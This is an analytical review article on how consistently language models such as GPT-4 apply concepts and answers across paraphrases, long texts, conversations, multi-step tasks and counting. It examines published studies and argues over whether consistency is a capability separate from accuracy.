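Agreement rises continuously with accuracy. If GPT-4 contradicts itself much less than GPT-3.5, this may simply be because it makes fewer mistakes. To show that consistency is a separate capability, a study has to find more agreement than the formula predicts from accuracy.

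Accuracy limits how often a model can disagree with itself across two wordings of a question. If it makes the same mistakes under both wordings, its answers always agree, whatever its accuracy. If it never gets the same question wrong under both, agreement falls to 2a − 1, where a is accuracy (last column of the table). A model that is right 70 per cent of the time could therefore agree with itself anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of the time, but one that is right 99 per cent of the time must agree with itself at least 98 per cent of the time.

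Agreement above the formula isn't proof of a separate capability, because questions differ in difficulty. A model that always gets the easy half of a test right and guesses on the other half has an accuracy of 75 per cent. Its answers to paired questions also match 75 per cent of the time, even though nothing in the model keeps its answers consistent. The formula gives only 62.5 per cent. The baseline must therefore account for how hard each question is. It must also be lower for questions with many possible answers, where two wrong answers seldom match and agreement is closer to a².

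### Paraphrases and swapped sentences

GPT-4 was not clearly more consistent than its predecessor in the first direct comparison. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, tested a version of ChatGPT dated 24 May 2023 and a version of GPT-4 dated 20 July, a date that matches none of OpenAI's snapshots. The models judged whether two sentences mean the same, whether one follows from another, and whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The researchers then paraphrased or negated a sentence, swapped the order, or linked three sentences in a chain, and counted how often the answers were inconsistent. They compared both models with Electra, an older and much smaller model fine-tuned for these tasks.

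| Check | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Electra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, same meaning | 9.4% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| Paraphrase, one sentence follows from another | 11.3% | 12.5% | 8.9% |
| Paraphrase, same word sense | 14.3% | 12.9% | 8.9% |
| Swapped order, same meaning | 13.0% | 11.0% | 5.3% |
| Swapped order, same word sense | 20.0% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Chain of three, same word sense | 12.3% | 3.6% | 46.5% |

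GPT-4 contradicted itself much less often than ChatGPT on two of the word-sense checks, and about as often or more often on most others. Across all tasks and two styles of prompt, Jang and Lukasiewicz found no discernible improvement in 77 per cent of the comparisons. However, each test had only about 140 to 290 items. With 200 items per model, a fall in contradictions from 15 to 10 per cent would usually be indistinguishable from chance, so the study is weaker evidence against a modest improvement than against a large one.

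Electra's results suggest that consistency isn't a single quantity. It handled paraphrases better than GPT-4 did but broke nearly half of the chains.

Some apparent contradictions result from a wrong first answer. Suppose a model wrongly judges that two equivalent sentences differ in meaning. Once the second sentence is negated, "different" is the right answer, but repeating it counts as a contradiction. Jang and Lukasiewicz also calculated the rate using only cases where the first answer was correct. This lowered GPT-4's rate of contradictions under negation on the same-meaning task from 33.5 to 7.6 per cent, and ChatGPT's from 26.0 to 7.0. Most of the apparent inconsistency, and nearly all of GPT-4's disadvantage, came from inaccurate first answers.

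In the study, GPT-4 changed its answer most often in a task that asks whether one sentence implies another. When the two sentences were swapped, it changed its answer 54.5 per cent of the time under one prompt and 17.0 per cent under another. The higher figure is the least informative of GPT-4's rates in the study, because swapping the sentences can change the correct answer. For example, "a dog is asleep" implies "an animal is asleep", but not the reverse.

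Under the first prompt, GPT-4 also changed its answer on 12.5 to 22.0 per cent of the paraphrases it had written. Either the paraphrases changed the meaning or GPT-4's judgement of the meaning was unstable. Moderate inaccuracy could produce rates like these. If a model answers two-option questions with 93 per cent accuracy and its errors are independent, its answers to a question and a paraphrase of it will contradict each other 13 per cent of the time.

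### Forecasts that have to fit together

GPT-4's gain is clearer in forecasting. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put 380 questions about the future, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Most of the questions came from an existing dataset, and the team created the rest, partly with GPT-4's help. Both models reasoned in writing before answering, and the team took the median of several runs. It used four checks:

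1. **Negation.** The chances that over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and that half or fewer will be, have to add up to one.
2. **Paraphrase.** Different wordings of a question should get the same probability.
3. **Monotonicity.** The number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall between 2025 and 2040.
4. **Bayes' rule.** For any two events, P(A given B) × P(B) has to equal P(B given A) × P(A).

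The team scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 | Average violation, GPT-3.5 | Average violation, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 0.28 | 0.25 |

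GPT-4 was much more consistent on three of the checks, though its forecasts were still often inconsistent. The cutoff for strong violations makes the improvement look somewhat sharper than it was. Under paraphrase, the number of strong violations fell by about 60 per cent, but the average violation fell by less than 40 per cent.

Fluri and colleagues attribute the poor results on Bayes' rule to its complexity, but their scoring also contributes. They score this check by the square root of the difference between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A), so a small mismatch counts as a strong violation. If a model puts P(A) at 0.5, P(B) at 0.4 and P(A given B) at 0.6, then P(B given A) has to be 0.48, and an answer of 0.39 is already a strong violation. In the negation check, the violation is strong only if the two probabilities add up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8.

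Random variation explains only part of the inconsistency. When the team asked exactly the same question four times, it found less than a fifth as many strong violations as when it paraphrased the question.

The team also tested whether improving one kind of consistency improves the others. They told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations under negation fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but they rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent under paraphrase and from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent under Bayes' rule. Each increase amounts to only about five questions, so the prompt may not have made either worse. Still, if all the checks depended on a single capability, strengthening it should have improved the other two as well.

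### Intermediate answers

Consistency matters for multi-step reasoning when one answer is a step towards another. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) calls a model compositionally consistent if its final answer stays the same when part of the problem is replaced with the model's own answer to that part. For example, a model that says 2 × 3 is 6 should give the same answer for (2 × 3) + (6/2) as for 6 + (6/2).

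They tested this on 400 arithmetic expressions, with numbers up to 999 and several levels of brackets, and on 400 questions about US geography that the models had to translate into a formal query language. A case counted as consistent only if the model also got the part right, so the rate combines consistency with accuracy.

They also tested hypothetical consistency, a model's ability to predict what it would write in another context. Each model first continued a passage from Wikipedia or a line of everyday dialogue. In a new prompt, it then had to pick the first one to six words of its own continuation from five options. The other four came from three other models and the original text, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

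| Model | Own words, Wikipedia | Own words, dialogue | Consistent, arithmetic | Consistent, geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada, babbage and curie | about chance | about chance | below davinci-003 | below davinci-003 |
| GPT-3 davinci-001 | about chance | above the smaller models | below davinci-003 | below davinci-003 |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 26–31% | 30–37% | under 50% | under 65% |
| GPT-4 | 18–27% | up to 60% | under 50%, but above davinci-003 | under 65% |

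GPT-4, tested in May and June 2023, was far better than davinci-003 at recognising its own dialogue but no better at recognising its own continuations of Wikipedia. The comparison is rough because the two models chose from different sets of options. The test also has little to do with conceptual consistency, since a model could use every concept consistently and still fail to recognise its own wording.

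The arithmetic results are more relevant. In 90 per cent of the inconsistent cases, the model got the part right but reached two different final answers. This could happen even if the model did not ignore its own intermediate result. The version with the part filled in is easier because it has one step fewer, and a model that sometimes makes mistakes will sometimes get only one of the two versions right. If a model got each step right 80 per cent of the time, it would solve a four-step expression 41 per cent of the time and its three-step version 51 per cent of the time. If its errors on the two versions were independent, it would get both right only 21 per cent of the time.

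Chen and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between correctness and consistency in arithmetic across the GPT-3 and GPT-4 models. All but one of the models were correct slightly more often than they were consistent. If errors were independent, the gap would have been wider, because a model that is right 40 per cent of the time would agree with itself on only about 16 per cent of open-ended problems. The most likely reason for the extra agreement is that the problems varied in difficulty, from short expressions to deeply nested ones. GPT-4 was higher on the same line as its predecessors, as we would expect if consistency is a graded ability tied to accuracy.

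In about 59 per cent of the failures on the geography questions, the model's translation of the whole question did not contain its translation of the part. Some of these were differences in notation. For example, a model might translate "Texas" one way on its own and another way inside a longer question, though both clearly refer to the state. More worked examples in the prompt made all the models more consistent on this task, probably in part because the examples showed which notation to use. In Jang and Lukasiewicz's tests, by contrast, two worked examples raised the rate at which ChatGPT contradicted itself on swapped word-sense questions from 20.0 to 39.5 per cent.

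### Facts that work in one direction

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it failed to name Tom Cruise. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got the right name 79 per cent of the time. They then took the 1,573 pairs of parent and child that GPT-4 had identified and asked for the child. GPT-4 named the child in only 33 per cent of these pairs, although one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. (A caption in the same paper gives 28 per cent.)

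They suspected that GPT-4's training text put the celebrity's name before the parent's far more often than the reverse. They could not check this, so they controlled the order themselves by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact always gave the name and description in the same order. When a question followed that order, the largest GPT-3 model named the right person 96.7 per cent of the time. When it had seen a fact only with the name first, it almost never produced the name from the description.

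This failure is close to all-or-nothing, and the scoring does not explain it. The team also compared the probability the model gave the right name with the probability it gave a random name from the same set, and detected no difference. If the model had partly learned the reverse fact, the right name should have scored higher on this continuous measure. The failure also appeared in every size of GPT-3 the team tried, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, so it does not separate weaker models from stronger ones.

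Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the result is weaker evidence about the model's grasp of logic than it may seem. GPT-4 has difficulty retrieving facts it learned in training. Its 33 per cent is therefore better read as the share of facts it could retrieve in reverse than as a degree of reversing ability. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) suggests that the problem was hard to notice at first because web text states the most common facts in both directions.

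The way developers train these models is part of the cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) describes a different fine-tuning objective that raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama by about 70 percentage points on one reversal task. People have a milder form of the same problem. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) notes that they also find it harder to recall information in reverse.

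### Defining a concept and using it

Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues gave "conceptual consistency" a technical definition before GPT-4, in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (2022). They wanted to know whether a model that correctly answers a question about mountains also knows related facts, such as that trees grow on mountains. They linked multiple-choice questions about common sense to true and false statements about the concepts in each question. A model is conceptually consistent if its knowledge of those statements predicts whether it answers the question correctly.

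To compute the measure, they rank the questions by how well the model knows the background. For each question the model answered correctly, they find the share of correct answers among the questions ranked at least as high, then average these shares. The result is 1 if every question the model got right ranks above every question it got wrong.

Conceptual consistency rose with model size, up to 66 billion parameters, but stayed low. The rise is hard to interpret because the measure goes up with accuracy even if background knowledge predicts nothing. With a random ranking, the measure is about 0.40 for a model that gets 40 per cent of the questions right and about 0.60 for one that gets 60 per cent right. A larger model could therefore score higher just by answering more questions correctly. Sahu and colleagues had to correct for a similar problem in their background questions, because some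 small models said "yes" to nearly everything and so seemed to know more than they did.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models, including the GPT-4-class model GPT-4o, could define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then use them. The models had to decide whether something was an example of a concept, produce an example under given conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme.

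The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For concepts it had defined correctly, GPT-4o misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples, while guessing would misclassify 50 per cent. It also failed 38 per cent of the tasks that asked for an example and 35 per cent of the editing tasks.

Mancoridis and colleagues infer from this that exams written for people are not valid tests of models that misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. An exam can test people's understanding, they argue, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. They call a set of questions a keystone if nobody who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly. A model that passes the keystone and still misapplies the concept must misunderstand it in a way that no person does, which they call potemkin understanding.

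A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions and standard problems without understanding them. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and simulated keystones that also included several correct classifications, but adding these helped only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. If its errors were independent, a model that answered each question correctly 90 per cent of the time would pass that test about 35 per cent of the time. All-or-nothing scoring may therefore partly explain why the improvement was small.

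The comparison with people also needs firmer support. To show that the tasks were not too hard, the team gives examples of mistakes that it thinks no person who understood the concept would make, but it does not report how often people who gave correct definitions failed the same tasks. Some of the psychology questions involved judging whether posts from an online forum showed a particular bias, which informed people could disagree about. The experiment does show that GPT-4o could define concepts much more reliably than it could use them. Since using a concept is often harder than defining it, a graded ability could produce the same gap.

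### Whether stronger models agree with themselves more

Chess programs are a clear example of consistency improving with strength. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person, on positions that are equivalent under the rules, such as a board without pawns and the same board rotated. It sometimes evaluated two equivalent positions very differently. When the program searched eight times as many positions before answering, these failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The failures followed an almost straight downward line on logarithmic scales as the search grew, without suddenly disappearing at any point.

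Language models follow no such simple pattern. Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine of them to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate prompt whether it was an example. They also had each model write new questions related to exam questions it had answered correctly. The model answered the new questions, sometimes with a deliberate mistake, and then graded its own answers. The table gives plain percentages instead of the paper's rescaled values, so guessing would give 50 per cent in every column except the second.

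| Model | Misclassified examples | Failed to produce an example | Disagreed about its own example | Graded its own answer inconsistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 30.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 9.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | – | – | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 6.5% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 6.5% | 41% |
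| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 23.5% | 39% | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | – | – | 1.5% | 33% |

The third column is the best evidence in these studies that consistency can vary separately from accuracy. GPT-4o and R1 had similar error rates when classifying and producing examples, but GPT-4o's answers contradicted each other 16 times as often as R1's. If each model had made independent errors in this test at the rates in the first two columns, both models' answers would have contradicted each other about 44 per cent of the time. The real baseline is probably lower, because a model's own examples are likely to be easier to judge than those experts collected, but that applies to both models, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

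If this is a separate capability, GPT-4o has less of it than any other model in the table. Training for reasoning may help, since o3-mini and R1 have the lowest rates, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 come close without that training. No model falls between Llama's 9.5 per cent and Claude's 30.5, although nine models are too few to show whether this gap is a real break.

The models rank very differently in the last column. Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o graded their own answers most consistently, and Gemini, which rarely disagreed about its own examples, was the least consistent.

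## Consistency across long texts, conversations and tasks

Related questions in separate prompts can show that a model contradicts itself, but not over what distance it can keep a concept or commitment consistent. To measure that, researchers vary the distance between the parts that must be consistent. This can be the amount of text between two passages, the number of messages an instruction spans, or the number of steps in a task. As with difficulty, a discrete ability should fail abruptly beyond a certain distance, while a graded one should decline steadily as the distance grows.

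The original GPT-4's context window was too small for tests on very long texts, so most of the evidence comes from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, whose windows hold 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 words.

### Advertised and effective length

A model may become unreliable long before its context window is full. Developers often check for this with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one sentence in a long, unrelated text. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that this test measures only a superficial kind of understanding, and offer a benchmark of 13 tasks instead. Eight are versions of the needle test, some with several needles or with decoys. In the others, the model has to find the most frequent words, answer questions from a few relevant paragraphs among many irrelevant ones, or track variables. In the tracking task, the text might state that X1 is 12345,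 much later that X2 equals X1, and later still that X3 equals X2. The model has to list every name that stands for 12345. This task comes closest to testing long-range conceptual consistency, because the model has to keep track of each name's value however far apart the statements are.

The team tested each model on 500 examples of every task at each length. The table gives average scores over all 13 tasks for some of the models.

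| Model | Advertised window | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 96.7 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 128K | 96.6 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 96.5 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64K | 95.6 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 84.7 | 31.7 |
| DBRX | 32K | 95.1 | 93.8 | 83.6 | 63.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

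Hsieh and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest text on which its average score stays above 85.6 per cent, the score of Llama 2 7B, a small older model, at 4,000 tokens. By this rule, GPT-4 Turbo's effective length is 64,000 tokens, half of what OpenAI advertised. But its score declines gradually, from 96.6 per cent at 4,000 tokens to 93.2 at 32,000, 87.0 at 64,000 and 81.2 at 128,000, so the effective length depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 90 per cent, it would be 32,000 tokens, and with a cutoff of 80 per cent, it would be the full 128,000.

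An average over 13 tasks could still hide a sudden failure on one of them. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) identifies the model as the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo and gives its scores on the needle tasks at the longest length. The model found a single needle every time and averaged 89.6 per cent over all eight needle tasks. Its average over all 13 tasks was 81.2 per cent, so it must have averaged about 68 per cent on the other five.

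DBRX and Mixtral break down suddenly, but only on texts longer than their advertised context windows. Hsieh and colleagues saw the same pattern in models of equal size trained on texts of different lengths. Scores fell by a similar amount with each doubling of the text up to the longest length used in training, then dropped abruptly. These sudden drops reflect the length of text that developers prepared each model for, much as a limit on output length can make accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapse.

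### True and false claims about novels

Karpinska and colleagues wanted a test closer to real reading than RULER's artificial texts. Their benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, all but four of them published in 2023 or 2024. The claims in each pair concern the same event or character, but one is true and the other false. A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. It scores a point only if it judges both claims correctly, so it gets nothing if it contradicts itself by calling both true. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

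| Model | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 40.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% |
| Command R, the best open model | 22.5% |

People found the task easy. Other readers of the same books agreed with the labels on 148 of 152 single claims, or 97.4 per cent. If their errors were independent, they would get both claims right in about 95 per cent of pairs. On the same assumption, GPT-4o's score on pairs means it would get about 75 per cent of single claims right. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were clearly better than chance and far worse than people, so they had the ability to some degree.

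Distance in the text explains only part of the low scores, because the models also failed many pairs that one or two sentences of the book were enough to decide. On average, they got 59.8 per cent of these pairs right, compared with 41.6 per cent of pairs that depended on the book as a whole. The first figure is rough, because only about 15 of the 121 pairs the team classified needed only a sentence or two.

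Shortening the text did not help GPT-4o either. In one experiment, it got 51.0 per cent of the pairs right when given only the 50 excerpts that a search program ranked most relevant to each claim, compared with 58.2 per cent on nearly the same set when given the whole book. The excerpts made up no more than 39 per cent of any book. Some may have lacked the necessary evidence, so the result doesn't show that length is harmless. NoCha also doesn't vary the distance between two passages in a controlled way, so it can't show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as that distance grows.

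### Instructions spread over a conversation

Users often supply the details of a request bit by bit over a conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One instruction was a school mathematics problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. In the first message, the user asks only how long it will be before he is ready, and in later ones adds how fast he works, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

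The team tested 15 models, ten times on each instruction. As a control, they also put all the pieces into a single message, to check whether dividing up the instruction had lost information. GPT-4o's average scores were:

| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces spread over messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| Query a database | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 |
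| Issue commands to other software | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| Describe a table | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 |
| Solve a school mathematics problem | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 |
| Summarise about 20 documents | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 |

The control scores are mostly close to the originals, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss. Averaged over all models and tasks, scores fell by 39 per cent when the pieces came in separate messages. The loss may be larger in practice, because the model could make several attempts in each simulated conversation, which ended as soon as it gave a right answer.

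Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts, aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score across runs, and unreliability is the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. They conclude that the models mainly became less reliable and lost little ability.

These measures separate ability from reliability less cleanly than they appear to. On four of the six tasks, an answer is either right or wrong. A model that solves such a problem in two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, the same as a model that solves it every time. Its unreliability is also 100, as it would be with eight successes, so a fall from eight successes to two would change neither measure. The results do show that a model often solves a problem in one conversation and fails it in another, like the coin-flip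 model that solves half of a test by chance, so the ability looks graded on individual problems.

The effect of adding messages is more abrupt. The team tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 31 instructions, splitting each across two to eight messages. Both models became much less reliable with two messages, and splitting the instructions further made no major difference. If the models were gradually losing track of the conversation, eight messages should have been much worse than two.

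A better explanation is that the models answer too early. Laban and colleagues found that they tend to fill in missing details with assumptions, propose a complete solution, and then rely too heavily on it when new information arrives. Repeating all the pieces of the instruction in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6 per cent, but it scored 93.0 when it had the whole instruction from the start. Distance can't explain the remaining gap, since the final message contained everything GPT-4o needed. Its earlier answers, which were still in the context window, are a more likely cause.

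Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also deny that the models lack the capability. They attribute the performance loss to a gap between what users intend and what models take them to mean, and report a method that significantly reduces it in several models. This fits the result with two messages, since a vague opening request can mean several things and the model may guess wrong.

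Stronger models had higher absolute scores, but in these conversations they kept about the same share of their single-message performance as weaker ones. GPT-4.1 kept 62 per cent and GPT-4o kept 58, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept 62. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64 and 61 per cent. There is no sign that any generation of models up to mid-2025 had solved the problem.

### Long tasks with the plan supplied

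A model can fail a long task because it doesn't know what to do or because it makes a mistake while doing it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests only the second, execution. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the user gives the model a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no plan, because the user chooses each word, and no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is always in the prompt.

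If every step succeeds independently with probability p and the model never recovers from a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with a chance of success s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

This is the formula for multiplying per-step probabilities, solved for the number of steps.

| Per-step reliability | Steps at an 80% chance of no mistakes | Steps at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 7 |
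| 0.95 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 223 | 693 |

When p, the model's accuracy on a single step, is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the run. A model that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent on single steps gains less than one percentage point on a short test, but it can handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues point out that METR's time horizons could therefore grow exponentially even while gains on single steps shrink, so a large jump in the length of task a model can complete is weak evidence of a new ability.

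The team tested several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of open models. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy must therefore have averaged less than 95.5 per cent per turn. At a constant 99 per cent, it would have had about an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake.

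Per-step reliability was therefore not constant, and the team edited the record of earlier turns to find out why. Even when the record contained only correct totals, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when the team inserted wrong totals, and the more they inserted, the more it fell. They call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. Self-conditioning may occur because training teaches a model to continue a text the way it began, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

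Self-conditioning makes errors dependent on one another, but like other errors that carry forward, it affects a run only after the first mistake. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step until its first mistake and 10 per cent afterwards, its chance of completing 100 steps perfectly is 37 per cent, the same as if the error rate had stayed at 1 per cent. But the expected number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 4.3, and the runs that go wrong contain nearly seven mistakes on average. Complete runs would include many perfect ones and many bad ones, which could look like an ability that is either present or absent.

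According to Sinha and colleagues, reasoning models largely avoid self-conditioning. They can also carry out many more steps within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps without writing them out, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If errors were independent, a model would need to get each step right about 99.84 per cent of the time to have an even chance of completing 432 steps, and about 99.97 per cent of the time for 2,100. On that assumption, a difference of only 0.13 percentage points per step would account for GPT-5's run being almost five times as long as Claude's.

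### Counting until the count fails

The best evidence for an all-or-nothing pattern comes from a simpler task, counting. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked 126 model variants how many times a symbol appears in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a". Each model counted correctly up to some length and then failed abruptly, often answering with a round number such as 500 or 1,000.

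Dai and Fan extended the test to 205 models in a later revision of *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026). They asked each model about sequences of one item, two items and so on, without access to other software. They define a model's counting capacity as the length at which it no longer gives the exact answer more than half the time. The median was 50 items and the maximum 627, although the models' context windows could hold sequences thousands of times longer.

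Exact-match scoring doesn't explain how suddenly accuracy falls. If a model with a capacity of 50 had the same small chance of losing count at every item, its accuracy would fall from 80 per cent at 16 items to 20 per cent at 116, a range twice as long as its capacity. In the models that Dai and Fan tested repeatedly, that range was typically only a tenth as long as the capacity. For Claude Fable 5, which has a capacity of 317, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent between 313 and 345 items.

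Accuracy falls steeply, but not in a single step. In the revision, Dai and Fan say that their method locates the transition and that they don't claim it is instantaneous. Near the limit, a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Many wrong answers are small errors, while others are off by exactly 100.

Vision models show a similar pattern. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested how many dots they could count exactly and found that each model had its own limit. The limit was about 150 dots for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is very uncertain. Above that limit, both models undercounted.

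### What happens inside the network

Dai and Fan first looked for the cause in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that made its first mistake at 27 items. With slightly more items, it began to repeat the same wrong answers, first 60 and later 100. While its answers were right, the team could read the count from the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. One combination of these numbers rose linearly with the count, but this relationship disappeared at the length where the answers went wrong.

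To test whether the activations determine the answer, the team copied them from one prompt into another with a different number of items. The answer changed, which is good evidence that the copied activations carry the count. But when the team restored the straight-line signal to its proper value in sequences that were too long, the model did not reliably recover, so the signal is only part of the counting mechanism. Dai and Fan suggest that the network has a limited supply of internal states for counting, like a person counting on their fingers.

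In their revision, however, six other open models retained some information about the count beyond the limit. In the early layers of five of them, the signal kept rising with the true count at a third to a half of its earlier rate, and in the sixth it barely rose. In the last layers, the signal fell as the count rose. The models' answers failed more suddenly than their early layers lost information about the count, so a sharp limit in behaviour doesn't imply an equally sharp one throughout the network.

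The limit also depends on the form of the question. GPT-4.1 could count up to 101 when the symbol was "b", 55 when it was "a", and 39 when spaces separated the "a"s instead of commas. As with the ciphers, a change that leaves the method the same can greatly affect performance, even though each form has its own sharp limit.

### A sharp limit, but no break between generations

Dai and Fan tested several versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI withdrew them. They requested the first simply as "gpt-4", so it was probably the June 2023 snapshot.

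| Model | Counting capacity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (version not specified) | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 101 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 |

GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 snapshot from the same month could each count only up to a limit, and GPT-4's limit was slightly lower. The difference means little, because repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 per cent, but a large gain would still have been visible. This is evidence that GPT-4 had not gained a new ability to keep track of long sequences, which should have let it count much further than GPT-3.5.

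Later models tend to have higher capacities, but not always. The median was 35 for the four models from 2023, 27 for those from 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. Over the same period, the median context window grew about 80-fold. Capacity fell from 618 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 158 for Claude Opus 4.7, both without reasoning, which was one of the largest changes between neighbouring versions. Claude Opus 5 reached 179 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 518.

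Reasoning at length didn't raise the typical capacity either. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, and the median change was zero, although the models typically used 224 times as many tokens with it on. They think this is because a model can't easily link its notes to particular symbols when the symbols are identical. If it writes that it has reached 40, it can't easily find the fortieth "a" again. Reasoning did help models track objects that swapped places between named positions, raising the number of swaps they could follow by a median factor of 4.6.

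It is unclear how much the counting limit matters for more ordinary kinds of consistency. Across 24 models, those that could count further also tended to have longer METR time horizons, even after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability. They compared counting with 66 benchmarks, and the relation survived a correction for that number, but they don't claim that a model has to count well to complete long tasks. A model that has to use a term in the same sense throughout a report can look back at its earlier uses, so it may not need to keep the kind of silent count that fails here.
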